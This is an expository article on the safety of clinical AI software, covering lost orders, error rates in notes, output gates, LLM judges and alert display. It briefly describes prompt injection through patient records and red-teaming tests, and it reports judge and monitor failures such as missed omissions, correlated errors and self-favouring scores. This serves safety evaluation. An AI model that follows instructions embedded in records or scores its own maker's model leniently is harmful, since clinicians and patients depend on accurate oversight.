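Hospital software can lose a doctor's orders even when it doesn't use a language model. In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, switched its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, to a new electronic health record from Cerner, later bought by Oracle. By June 2021, the new record had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for scans, tests, appointments and other services. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general, explains where the orders went.

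To place an order, a doctor had to choose from a menu that listed every location in the facility, including those the software could not match to that type of order. When a doctor picked one of these, the record accepted the signature, gave no warning and sent the order to an "unknown queue". The staff who were supposed to act on the order never received it. Most of them did not know the queue existed, and until March 2022 the department could not list its contents without the vendor's help.

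Patients were the first to notice the problem, asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported a lost order, and the next day the vendor's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders.

In one case, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went into the queue, but no appointment followed. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line with a plan for suicide and was admitted to a psychiatric ward.

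The department's clinicians reviewed 1,286 orders and identified 149 harmful events, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. The department defines minor harm as involving no injury and no extra care, so the total makes the harm sound worse than it was. VA OIG did not independently check the department's data.

Department leaders disputed much of the report. The deputy secretary attributed unfulfilled orders mainly to human error, such as data entry mistakes, and objected to the inclusion of radiology orders, which made up 77% of the total. The inspector general replied that the menu had offered the invalid locations and that radiology staff had to deal with each lost order. The inspector general's position is stronger because the department's old record system warned doctors about an invalid order and blocked the signature, so the same mistake could not cause a signed order to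 be lost.

The queue was designed to catch undeliverable orders, and the inspector general agreed that it worked as intended. An FMEA that described its function that way would have found nothing wrong with it. An STPA team would have had to ask what happens if an order never reaches radiology and how the doctor would find out. The doctor's screen would have shown the order as successful.

In December 2021, fourteen months after the switch, the department scored the queue for severity, frequency and detectability, nearly the same three factors as in FMEA. It rated the danger as major, frequent and very difficult to detect. Customers had been discussing problems with the queue on Cerner's user forum since 2014.

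The repairs only partly fixed the problem. The vendor removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. On 23 June 2022, the head of the modernisation programme told the inspector general that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspector general's staff had checked the queue that morning and found 522 orders in it.

VA OIG recommended an evaluation of the queue and the repairs, and closed that recommendation as implemented. It also recommended a review of why the vendor had not warned the department, but closed that one as not implemented. According to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026), the department paused most rollouts of the record in April 2023 because of problems that included usability and patient safety. In January 2026, it was preparing to resume them that April, and 32 of the inspector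 general's recommendations were not fully implemented.

An AI assistant that drafts referrals and fills in the location from such a menu could lose them in the same way, even if its referral letters were excellent.

### Failures to look for

A team that starts with a blank page will forget things, so it helps to have a list. These failures can all occur while the model itself works normally:

| Failure | Clinical effect | How to detect it |
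|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Advice rests on another person's allergies, results or treatment limits | Compare patient identifiers at retrieval, display and write-back |
| Missing or stale data | A dose or diagnosis ignores the latest result | Compare retrieved values and dates with the source system |
| Truncated record | An allergy falls outside the size limit and the summary still looks complete | Count documents sent against documents held; put a known fact at the end of a long test record |
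| Changed units | A normal value looks dangerous, or a dangerous one looks normal | Keep each number with its unit; compare it with earlier results |
| Negation or warning lost in parsing | "No clot" becomes "clot", or a dose loses its "stop if" | Compare the displayed text with the model's raw output |
| Late output | The doctor decides without it, or acts on it after the patient has changed | Measure the time from request to display; show the time of the data |
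| Output delivered to nobody | A referral or warning waits where no one looks | Require an acknowledgement; count items sent and items opened |
| Record text taken as an instruction | The answer leaves something out or drifts from the task | Plant harmless instructions in test records and check that the answer stays the same |

A simple plausibility check can miss a change of units. A blood sugar of 40 is dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre, the usual unit in the United States, and dangerously high in millimoles per litre, which British hospitals use. Both readings occur in real patients, and they require opposite treatments.

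The failure in the last row happens because the model receives the developer's instructions and the patient's documents in one block of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, but the failure can also occur without an attacker. For example, a referral letter might include a request to disregard an earlier medication list, and a model summarising the letter might follow that request.

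*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of York, gives a longer list of failures and their causes, grouped under software, hardware, the user and the environment. The software part lists failure modes and their usual causes for each stage of a typical agent: recognising speech, working out what the person wants, deciding what to do and wording the reply. In one example, speech recognition turns "ok urgent referral" into "ok her age is two", and the agent then asks whether the patient is 2. Aftab used the list alongside a hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step. The study found a confusion of units in an assistant for diabetes in pregnancy.

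The most useful lesson for hospital software is that failures can begin with the clinical supervisor, who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. Aftab had at first treated the human user mainly as the patient, but the analysis of an agent already deployed in NHS hospitals found failures that began with the supervisor. The list then gained a separate entry for human reviewers, with causes that include overload, time pressure, poor training and wrong data entry.

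Aftab warns that the list may not cover all the failures of language models. The list was designed for systems with separate modules, where an analyst can often trace a wrong reply to the stage that caused it. A language model may interpret the question, decide on the answer and word it in a single call, which leaves no intermediate steps to inspect. The list also has no entry for retrieving a patient's record, the step that fails in the kidney example. The thesis then uses its failure analysis in a safety argument for the NHS agent.

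### Measuring errors in clinical notes

An occurrence score can be based on error counts where they exist. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors sentence by sentence in notes drafted from consultations, using a review platform called CREOLA. All of them worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product drafts clinical notes. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. The method and the effects of changing the software around the model remain more relevant.

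The study compared 18 configurations on 25 primary care consultations each, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors reviewed every note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers marked 191 sentences, or 1.47%, as hallucinations. Thirty per cent of these were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. The reviewers also found 1,712 omissions, a rate of 3.45%.

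The two percentages have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, many of which don't belong in a note. The rates are easier to compare per note, at about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions.

The first step in grading harm was to class an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By this measure, 44% of hallucinations were major but only 17% of omissions, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that they produced 286 major errors, against 84 from hallucinations. A manufacturer that addressed only hallucinations would have left most of the major errors in place.

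The team then rated major errors by likelihood and consequence, each on a five-point scale, and combined the two ratings in a grid. The consequence scale accounted for how many patients an error could affect, so one death counted as "major" and several as "catastrophic". On the likelihood scale, "very low" meant less than 1%, which could still be nearly 500 errors at 50,000 uses a year. A sample of 25 notes is too small to show that an error is that rare, because even if none of them contains it, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

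Changes to the prompt and the workflow had large effects, in both directions:

| Change, tested on 25 notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Revised template and style rules, including instructions to record important negative findings and mark missing information as unknown | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 |
| Extra step that extracts facts from the transcript before the model writes the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 |

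The extra step, which broke the conversation into separate facts before writing, made the notes so much worse that the team dropped it before the full safety assessment. A developer might well have added this step as a safety measure because it seems careful.

A third series of tests covered notes in a fixed structure that record software can read. Over several rounds of prompt changes, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor omissions from 130 to 54, while hallucinations, major and minor, went from 4 to 3.

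These improvements would probably be smaller in practice. The developers revised their prompts after seeing the errors, then tested the new prompts on consultations from the same small collection. The revised template and style rules also changed many instructions at once, so it's unclear which changes helped. The pooled rates of 1.47% and 3.45% average over good and bad configurations, so they don't describe any actual product. One of the 18 configurations consisted of notes that clinicians wrote themselves, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes.

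The study provides evidence for the FMEA rows on the model and the prompt. Every transcript was complete and belonged to the right patient, so the study provides no evidence about retrieval or delivery.

### Turning failures into tests

Once a team has a list of failures, it can write tests for them. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, divides the software into three layers. One enforces rules on what may go in and come out, one builds the prompt and retrieves documents, and one connects the feature to the rest of the product and its users. The framework then assigns tests to six kinds of risk:

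| Risk | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with expert answers; checks that the right documents were retrieved and cited |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the system should refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | Invented identities planted in the data, followed by attempts to extract them |
| Bias | Pairs of prompts that differ only in, say, the patient's sex |
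| Instability after changes | A fixed set of cases, repeated whenever the model, prompt or documents change |
| Deliberate misuse | Attempts to break the rules, with each success kept as a permanent test |

Assigning tests to layers makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the kidney assistant gives a wrong dose and a separate retrieval test has also failed, the developer knows to check retrieval first. The practice of keeping every successful attack as a permanent test would work just as well for ordinary faults, such as the lost dosing interval.

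The framework draws on earlier research and on experience with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research product. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations and that it sets no pass marks. None of its six risks covers an answer that comes too late or reaches nobody, and wrong-patient errors have no category of their own. The framework's origins may explain these gaps, since such failures matter less when users are asking how to configure software.

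The kidney assistant could pass even the retrieval test, because such tests usually run on a fixed set of documents that always includes the newest result. To detect the problem with the overnight copy, a tester would have to enter a filtration rate of 28 for a fictitious patient in the laboratory's system, wait ten minutes and then ask the assistant for a dose.

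## Gates: deciding which outputs are released

The failure analysis of the kidney assistant ended with the requirement that no dose may appear until the software has confirmed with the laboratory's own system that no newer kidney result exists. A gate enforces such requirements. It takes in an output, sometimes with the prompt, the patient's record or a set of rules. It can then release the output, block it, change it (for example, by sending it back to the model for another attempt) or escalate it to a person.

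A gate can err by releasing a harmful output (a miss) or by stopping or flagging a sound one (a false alarm). Both error rates matter, because a gate could avoid all misses by blocking every output. False alarms can also hurt patients by delaying treatment.

### What the gate has access to

Suppose the overnight database lists a filtration rate of 92 for two patients, but this morning's tests found 92 for one and 28 for the other. The assistant recommends the standard dose for both in identical words. A gate that checks only those words has to treat both patients alike, so if it releases the sound advice, it also releases the dangerous advice. A more sophisticated gate would not help, because its input still wouldn't include this morning's results.

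Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this point on AI agents, programs that look up results and place orders in a simulated health record. The study started with 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models then judged every run. The measure was the difference

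Δ = P(flag | faulty copy) − P(flag | correct original).

A judge that flags everything scores 0. So does any judge whose input is the same for both runs. The results below are for judges with instructions to check each step:

| The judge receives | Δ, final answer unchanged by the error | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
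| Also the agent's queries and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell correct runs from faulty ones. Showing them the record's responses made the largest difference to false alarms. Showing them the agent's reasoning made them worse at spotting misreported values, perhaps because a fluent explanation made the wrong number look right.

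Even the judges given the most information would probably release the kidney advice. They received only what the agent had retrieved, and the kidney assistant retrieved a genuine result from the right patient. A gate can catch the error only if it queries the laboratory's system directly, because the overnight copy would return 92 again.

### Fixed rules and checks against the source

Fixed rules can cover maximum doses, permitted units and the patient's allergies. They always give the same decision for the same input, which makes them easy to test. A Malaysian hospital's experiment with an AI tool for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic, shows why such rules are useful. According to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, the tool's conventional calculation module was right in all 30 past cases, but the system still recommended doses above a preset safety threshold in 17% of them.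 A range check would stop those doses, but it would not catch the tool's advice on when to take the next blood sample, which was wrong in every case.

Rules also miss a dose that is within limits but wrong for the patient, and they handle free text poorly. They work best on actions with a clear structure. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a gate that checks each proposed action, such as an order or a referral, against the hospital's current policies and records why it approved or blocked the action.

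A check against the source compares what the model wrote with the documents it received. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built one for medical summaries. A language model scores each sentence of the summary five times for how well the source supports it, and the software flags the sentence if its average score is at or below a threshold.

CARE's way of choosing the threshold is more unusual. Take n documents whose unsupported sentences are already known, and let k be the number of documents in which at least one of them escapes the flags. The method picks the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while keeping

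(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk the hospital will accept. With 350 documents and α at 15%, unsupported sentences may escape in at most 51 documents. For a new document from the same population, the chance that one escapes is then no more than 15%. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the new document being a failure.

At this setting, CARE flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Bedi and colleagues call 15% a moderate target and do not offer it as a clinical recommendation. That target seems far too high for a medication list, and lowering it means flagging more sentences. The guarantee is an average over the whole population of documents, so the risk could be higher for some groups, such as patients with unusually complicated records.

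Omissions are harder to find because the software has to decide which source sentences matter and whether the summary covers them. In two collections of long hospital records, CARE highlighted 62% and 66% of the source sentences, so a doctor checking them would still have to read most of the record.

No check of this kind can detect an error in the source, so the kidney advice would pass.

### Classifiers, judges and abstention

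A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort outputs into safe and unsafe. General-purpose classifiers screen for content such as violence or illegal advice. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) presents a medical classifier and compares it with others on pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe answers caught with the share of flags that are correct. Random guessing would score about 50.

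The largest version of MedGuard scored above 90 on eight of the eleven tasks, but it scored 59 on drug interactions and 63 on drugs that are unsafe for a patient's condition. Two general-purpose classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, scored about 50 on both, and Claude Fable 5, a large general model, scored 57 and 67. These results come from a benchmark created by MedGuard's developers, but they had little reason to understate their product's performance on interactions. A hospital's existing interaction checker, which looks up drug pairs in a table, is probably a better tool for detecting interactions.

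Training can also make a classifier more likely to let outputs through. When the MedGuard team tried one form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the classifier began to favour the answer "safe". Its score on drug interactions fell to about 15.

A judge is a general language model that receives the output with instructions for assessing it. Judges are popular because the manufacturer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, without collecting thousands of labelled examples. However, they are much better at detecting errors in the text than omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best configurations caught 25% to 37% of the omissions planted in AI-written clinical notes. That is a serious weakness if products resemble the one studied by Asgari and colleagues, which produced far more major omissions than major hallucinations.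 When the judges were tested on real notes from vendors, detection and false alarms both rose sharply, so a manufacturer could not simply reuse the benchmark's settings.

Training a model on medical data does not necessarily make it a better judge. Ghafouri compared MedGemma with Gemma, the general model of the same size, and MedGemma did worse. MedGemma was also the only one of the six judges to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

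Abstention means the system declines to answer when its estimated confidence is low. Developers can estimate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, or by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Neither method would stop the kidney error, because the model would give the standard dose every time, and that dose is correct for the rate of 92 it was given. Models also tend to answer when they should not. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed facts needed for a safe answer and found that models still gave a definite answer in roughly 1 in 12 to 1 in 3 cases, depending on the model, the kind of input and the judge.

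Withholding a whole answer makes more sense when the answer is a single dose than when it is a long summary. Bedi and colleagues point out that one doubtful claim in a summary would mean discarding the entire draft, which is why CARE flags sentences instead.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the kidney assistant produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. The gate catches 80% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These are invented figures, and the halves are expected values:

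| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| Released | 10 | 902.5 | 912.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 1.1% of the outputs the gate releases are harmful (ten outputs), compared with 5% without a gate. The gate flags roughly 88 outputs, of which only 40 are harmful, so more than half of the flags are wrong even though the gate rarely flags a sound output.

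When a model produces fewer harmful outputs, a smaller share of the gate's flags are correct. If only 5 outputs in 1,000 were harmful, the same gate would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 50 sound ones. About one flag in 13 would then be correct, and reviewers might reasonably start to ignore the flags.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a similar result. Among 120 answers to medical questions, clinicians judged 6.7% unsafe and the automated judge flagged 44%. The judge flagged all eight answers that the clinicians considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were correct. With so few unsafe answers, its true miss rate could be as high as about 31%.

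### Where to set the threshold

Many gates produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which they block. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a false block. Releasing the output has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is the better choice when

p > B/(M + B).

If releasing an unsound output is 50 times as bad as blocking a sound one, the hospital should block any output with more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being unsound. It should therefore block even an output that has a 97% chance of being sound.

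A risk threshold only works if the gate's probabilities are accurate, so that about 2 in 100 outputs with an estimated risk of 2% really are harmful. The consequences of withholding an output also vary by task. If the gate withholds a routine summary, a doctor spends a few more minutes reading, but withholding an antibiotic dose recommendation for a patient in septic shock could be much more harmful. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to be right for the whole product.

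Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, provide real figures for this trade-off. They studied an assistant inside the health record at an academic medical centre, where users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each answer. From the question, the user's profession and department, and the language model in use, a simple statistical model predicted whether the user would reject the answer. It made this prediction before the assistant had written anything. The test covered 427 questions over 19 weeks:

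| Rejected answers flagged, of 168 | Accepted answers flagged, of 259 | Extra false flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 55 | 0.9 |
| 138 | 125 | 1.2 |
| 158 | 188 | 3.2 |
| 167 | 248 | 6.7 |

The first setting could justify withholding an answer, since it is almost always right when it flags one. But it misses 146 of the 168 rejected answers. The last setting flags 97% of all answers, so using it is nearly the same as checking every answer. Unell and colleagues suggest using the sensitive settings only for measures that take little effort, such as a warning or an extra automated check.

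A rejected answer isn't necessarily harmful. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners one of 40. Unell and colleagues think the physicians expected more clinical detail. A gate trained on these decisions would partly learn which users tend to reject answers.

### When two checks fail together

Most hospitals would put a human reviewer after the gate. Suppose the gate misses 20% of harmful outputs and the reviewer misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of harmful outputs get past both, or four of the 50 in the example.

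However, the harmful outputs that the gate misses are probably the more plausible ones, which are also harder for a person to spot. If the reviewer misses 70% of what the gate missed, 14% of harmful outputs get through, or seven instead of four. The hospital has to test the gate and the reviewer together to find this, because a reviewer who misses 70% of the gate's misses and 32.5% of the other harmful outputs still misses 40% overall. Even 40% may be optimistic. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics wholly or partly adopted the harmful advice they received in 59% of cases, though follow-up confirmed no resulting harm to patients.

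Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, if the assistant, the gate and the doctor's screen all draw on the overnight database, all three will show 92.

A judge built on a similar model creates the same problem. Models learn from much of the same text and go through similar further training, so if one has learned an outdated dosing rule, another may well have learned it too. Researchers have measured how far this goes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 would mean no relationship. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of two checks and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

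m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two checks miss 20% and 40% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.21, both will miss the same error about 12% of the time, compared with 8% if the misses were independent. The ten judges compared answers in general preference datasets, so the correlation for clinical errors could be higher or lower.

Buying the judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. The ten-judge study found about the same correlation across providers as within one. A different type of automated judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, made mistakes in the same places.

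There is still good reason not to let a model judge itself. In the study of missing information, the judge from GPT-5.5's own developer ranked it second for safety, while the other judges ranked it near the bottom. The effect was not statistically significant for that model alone, but it persisted across the panel after adjusting for how strict each judge was. Agreement among judges was not very reassuring either, because the stricter clinician disagreed with them on about one in four of the items on which they all agreed.

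A second check is more useful if it works differently and uses different data. Ghafouri combined the language-model judges with a rule-based checker with access to the full record, and together they caught 97% of the planted errors. The test probably made this combination look better than it is. The same checker had helped to select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them, and many of the planted errors were of the kinds it was written to find. The principle is still sound, and for the kidney assistant, a short piece of code connected to the laboratory would be more useful than a second language model reading the same prompt.

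### A gate that asks for revisions

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a system that answers patients' questions. A small controller model first sorts the question into a risk category and checks for signs of vulnerability such as pregnancy. It can request missing facts from the patient. It then adds instructions, such as not to prescribe, to the prompt from which GPT-4o-mini generates the answer.

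Two evaluators, both based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for hallucination. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it sends the evaluators' objections back to GPT-4o-mini for revision. After three failed attempts, it blocks the answer and advises the patient to consult a professional.

In the main result, safety violations fell from 19.7% to 2.8% on 466 questions from PatientSafeBench, a collection designed to provoke unsafe answers. This test compared GPT-4o-mini alone with GPT-4o-mini given the controller's instructions, so it did not measure the effect of the loop of assessment and revision. When the whole system was tested on the same questions, only one answer (0.2%) needed revision, and the system blocked 1.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better prompt, much as a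 short reminder reduced harmful choices in the Mount Sinai study.

Nasarian and colleagues mention structured criteria for violations but do not say which person or model applied them, and they report no clinicians' ratings. They report that 98.7% of the answers were fit for release, but this is the share that the system's own evaluators passed, so a harmful answer the evaluators missed counts as a success. In a separate test with 200 items, the hallucination evaluator gave a false answer a higher risk score than a true one only 77% of the time.

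The system was tested on benchmark questions rather than in deployment, so no patient acted on its answers, and it had no access to health records. The definition of a violation includes prescribing medication, which is reasonable for a chatbot but useless for the kidney assistant, whose purpose is to give a doctor a dose. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be too cautious and refer low-risk questions to doctors unnecessarily.

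*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against relying on automated scores. The researchers red-teamed 11 models, deliberately trying to make them fail, on 690 difficult clinical scenarios. GPT-5 scored the answers, and human reviewers then checked 760 of them, about 10%. The reviewers found clinically important failures that the automated scoring had missed, mostly in cases involving suicidal thoughts, chest pain or drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to overrate answers that sounded empathetic but left out a necessary safety step. It also sometimes missed cases where a model changed its recommendation for no clinical reason after the researchers altered the patient's demographic details.

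The study does not report a miss rate for GPT-5. The reviewers checked every high-risk case, every disagreement and some of the routine answers, so their sample overrepresents difficult cases. The clinicians changed a "substantial fraction" of the scores they reviewed, but the study does not give the number. Feier and colleagues all work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, and GPT-5 was one of the models scored. Still, the missing safety steps fit the finding that judges are bad at noticing omissions. An evaluator like CareGuardAI's could have the same weakness, which would go undetected without clinicians' ratings.

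### Gates in live clinical systems

Very little published evidence shows how well gates work in live clinical systems. Duke's Scout has a gate that checks for supporting evidence, but the published account describes a repair to it and gives no error rates. Unell and colleagues used real questions from a working hospital system, but their gate was simulated and never withheld an answer. ClinGuard ran on past hospital records, and its developers do not claim that it improves safety or reduces workload. The vancomycin tool's 30 cases were also retrospective.

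A preliminary study of 75 reviews tested CARE in conditions closer to clinical work. Clinicians found 50.4% of omissions on their own. When they had the software's highlights, either the clinician or the software identified 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians themselves identified only 60.3% with the highlights, so much of the improvement came from omissions that the software had marked but the clinician had not independently identified. The study did not measure effects on patients.

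*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, recommends an intermediate step called silent mode, in which the gate runs on real cases but its decisions are hidden from staff and do not affect care. This would provide both error rates under real conditions, as long as clinicians also grade a random sample of the outputs the gate would have released, since its misses would otherwise go undetected.

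Clinicians have to grade a large sample of released outputs to usefully estimate what the gate misses. In the invented example, 1.1% of released outputs are harmful, so they could expect to find only about three in a sample of 300, compared with about 33 in a sample of 3,000. Silent mode would still not show what doctors do when the gate blocks an answer they are waiting for.

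## Display: how the same model can have different effects

Suppose the kidney assistant now works as intended. The gate has confirmed with the laboratory that the newest filtration rate is 28, and the assistant recommends the reduced dose. The patient benefits only if the doctor sees this advice in time and acts on it, and both depend largely on how the software presents it.

### Choices on the screen

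The software can show advice on request or automatically. Advice on request never interrupts anyone, but doctors probably ask for help mostly when they feel unsure, so it can miss the cases in which they are confident and wrong. For example, a doctor who remembers a normal kidney test has no reason to ask. Automatic advice covers those cases, but it also appears on many prescriptions that were fine.

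The timing of the advice also matters. If the suggested dose appears before the doctor has decided, she may accept it without working out her own, which is a form of automation bias. If it appears afterwards, the software checks a decision she made independently. If the two doses differ, she has to reverse her decision to follow the advice, perhaps after she has explained the original dose to the patient.

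An interruptive alert, such as a pop-up that blocks the screen until the doctor responds, is hard to overlook. A passive alert, such as an icon, is easy to ignore, which is useful when the advice is trivial but dangerous when it is important. The main argument against interruptive alerts is alert fatigue, in which staff who see many alerts, most of them unhelpful, gradually stop paying attention to any of them, including the important ones. A gate whose flags are right only once in 13 times, like the one in the invented example, would be likely to cause alert fatigue.

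Software that has several comments can list them in any order or rank them by importance. In an unranked list, the kidney warning might come sixth, below five suggestions about the wording of the note. Ranking solves this problem if the ranking is correct. If the warning is ranked too low, readers are even more likely to miss it, because they expect the lower entries to be minor.

Sources help most when they are quick to check. A doctor can read a value and its date at a glance when they appear beside the dose, but a link to a long document may only make the advice look well supported to people who never open it.

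The software can also keep its advice separate from the order or, like the drafting assistant described earlier, write it straight into the order. Pre-filled text makes it easier for clinicians to follow good advice, but also to sign an order that contains a mistake.

### A button that returned text

Penda Health, the company that runs the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, has used the same model with two very different displays. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the visit notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the model's comments to the clinician. Penda's clinics provide primary care in and around Nairobi, and most of their clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about four years and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

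Penda introduced Version 1 in February 2024 as a button in the health record. The clinician pressed it, chose a type of feedback and received a block of text. The fullest option, "Comprehensive Consult", returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, missing tests, gaps in the history and treatment. The clinician could carry on without reading them.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the system's use from July to September 2024. Clinicians pressed the button in 47% of 78,366 consultations. The share varied widely between clinics, from 29% at the least active clinic in July to 81% at the most active in September. A panel of Kenyan doctors then reviewed 1,469 visits in which the clinician had chosen the comprehensive option.

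The panel found hallucinations in 50 responses, or 3.4%. In one, the model had expanded "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". Nearly all the advice agreed with local guidelines, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. The reviewers considered 37 of these a major concern and 78 a minor one. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and no resulting harm was found at follow-up.

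In 917 visits (62%), clinicians made no changes to their notes in response to the model's advice. In 362 of these visits, the notes contained a potentially harmful plan and the model had offered useful guidance.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on helpful advice (22%). The 58% is 67 out of 115. The 22% depends on how many visits had a risk in the clinician's original notes, and the paper gives two different numbers for this. The text gives 547, but a table lists 118 visits in which the advice removed or reduced the risk and 548 in which it did not, for a total of 666.

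The 548 visits seem to include 128 that belong elsewhere: 115 with harmful advice from the model and 13 in which clinicians introduced a new risk on their own. Excluding these leaves 538 visits with an original risk, close to the number in the text. The 22% is therefore about right, and would be 18% even with 666 as the denominator.

The comparison is still misleading. Researchers audited the cases that the panel had flagged as major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. If the clinician then left the notes unchanged, the reviewers could count the error as adopted advice, whereas leaving them unchanged after helpful advice counted as ignoring it. At least part of the difference may therefore reflect a habit of moving on without changing the notes, whether or not clinicians read the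 text box, rather than a preference for bad advice.

The rate of harmful advice is also uncertain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team had earlier rated 99 outputs of version 1 and found none harmful. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers very probably applied different standards.

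When Penda redesigned the tool, it had two explanations for the limited uptake. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes it to the button, because clinicians had to interrupt the consultation to ask for help. The other explanation concerns the content of the suggestions. According to Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians in a parallel study by Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026), lost confidence in the tool when its suggestions did not fit their setting, for example when it suggested a drug that the clinic did not stock.

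### Signals that appear by themselves

Version 2, which Penda built in early 2025, changed both the display and the prompt:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | Clinician presses a button | Clinician leaves a key field, such as diagnosis or medications |
| Shows | A block of text | A green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up |
| Clinician has to | Do nothing | Acknowledge red pop-ups; opening the others is optional |
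| Prompt | Role and task, without Kenyan guidelines | Adds local context, guideline summaries and examples of each colour |

Green means the model flagged no concerns, yellow means moderate concerns and red means a critical problem. Each colour comes with a short reason and a suggested action. The clinician can keep the original plan even after a red pop-up.

The model chooses the colour by following definitions and examples in the prompt, so Penda adjusted the threshold for interrupting clinicians by rewriting the prompt. The gates described earlier often have a numerical score to adjust instead. Penda added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. When red alerts appeared constantly for incomplete patient histories, it made the criteria more lenient, because clinicians would have had to change how they wrote notes too much to meet the original criteria.

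Korom and colleagues describe several faults that had little to do with the model's medical knowledge. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, which was awkward to take back. Running the check when the clinician left a field solved this but created a loop. Acknowledging a red alert about one field counted as leaving another, which triggered a new check and sometimes another red alert about unfinished notes.

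The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. The tick was added to show that the check had finished. (What clinicians should conclude when no signal appears is a question for the design of the fallback.) After the launch, many simultaneous requests slowed the tool so much that feedback came too late to be useful. Penda's engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had already chosen the model partly for speed, because it valued quick feedback over the better answers that slower reasoning models might give.

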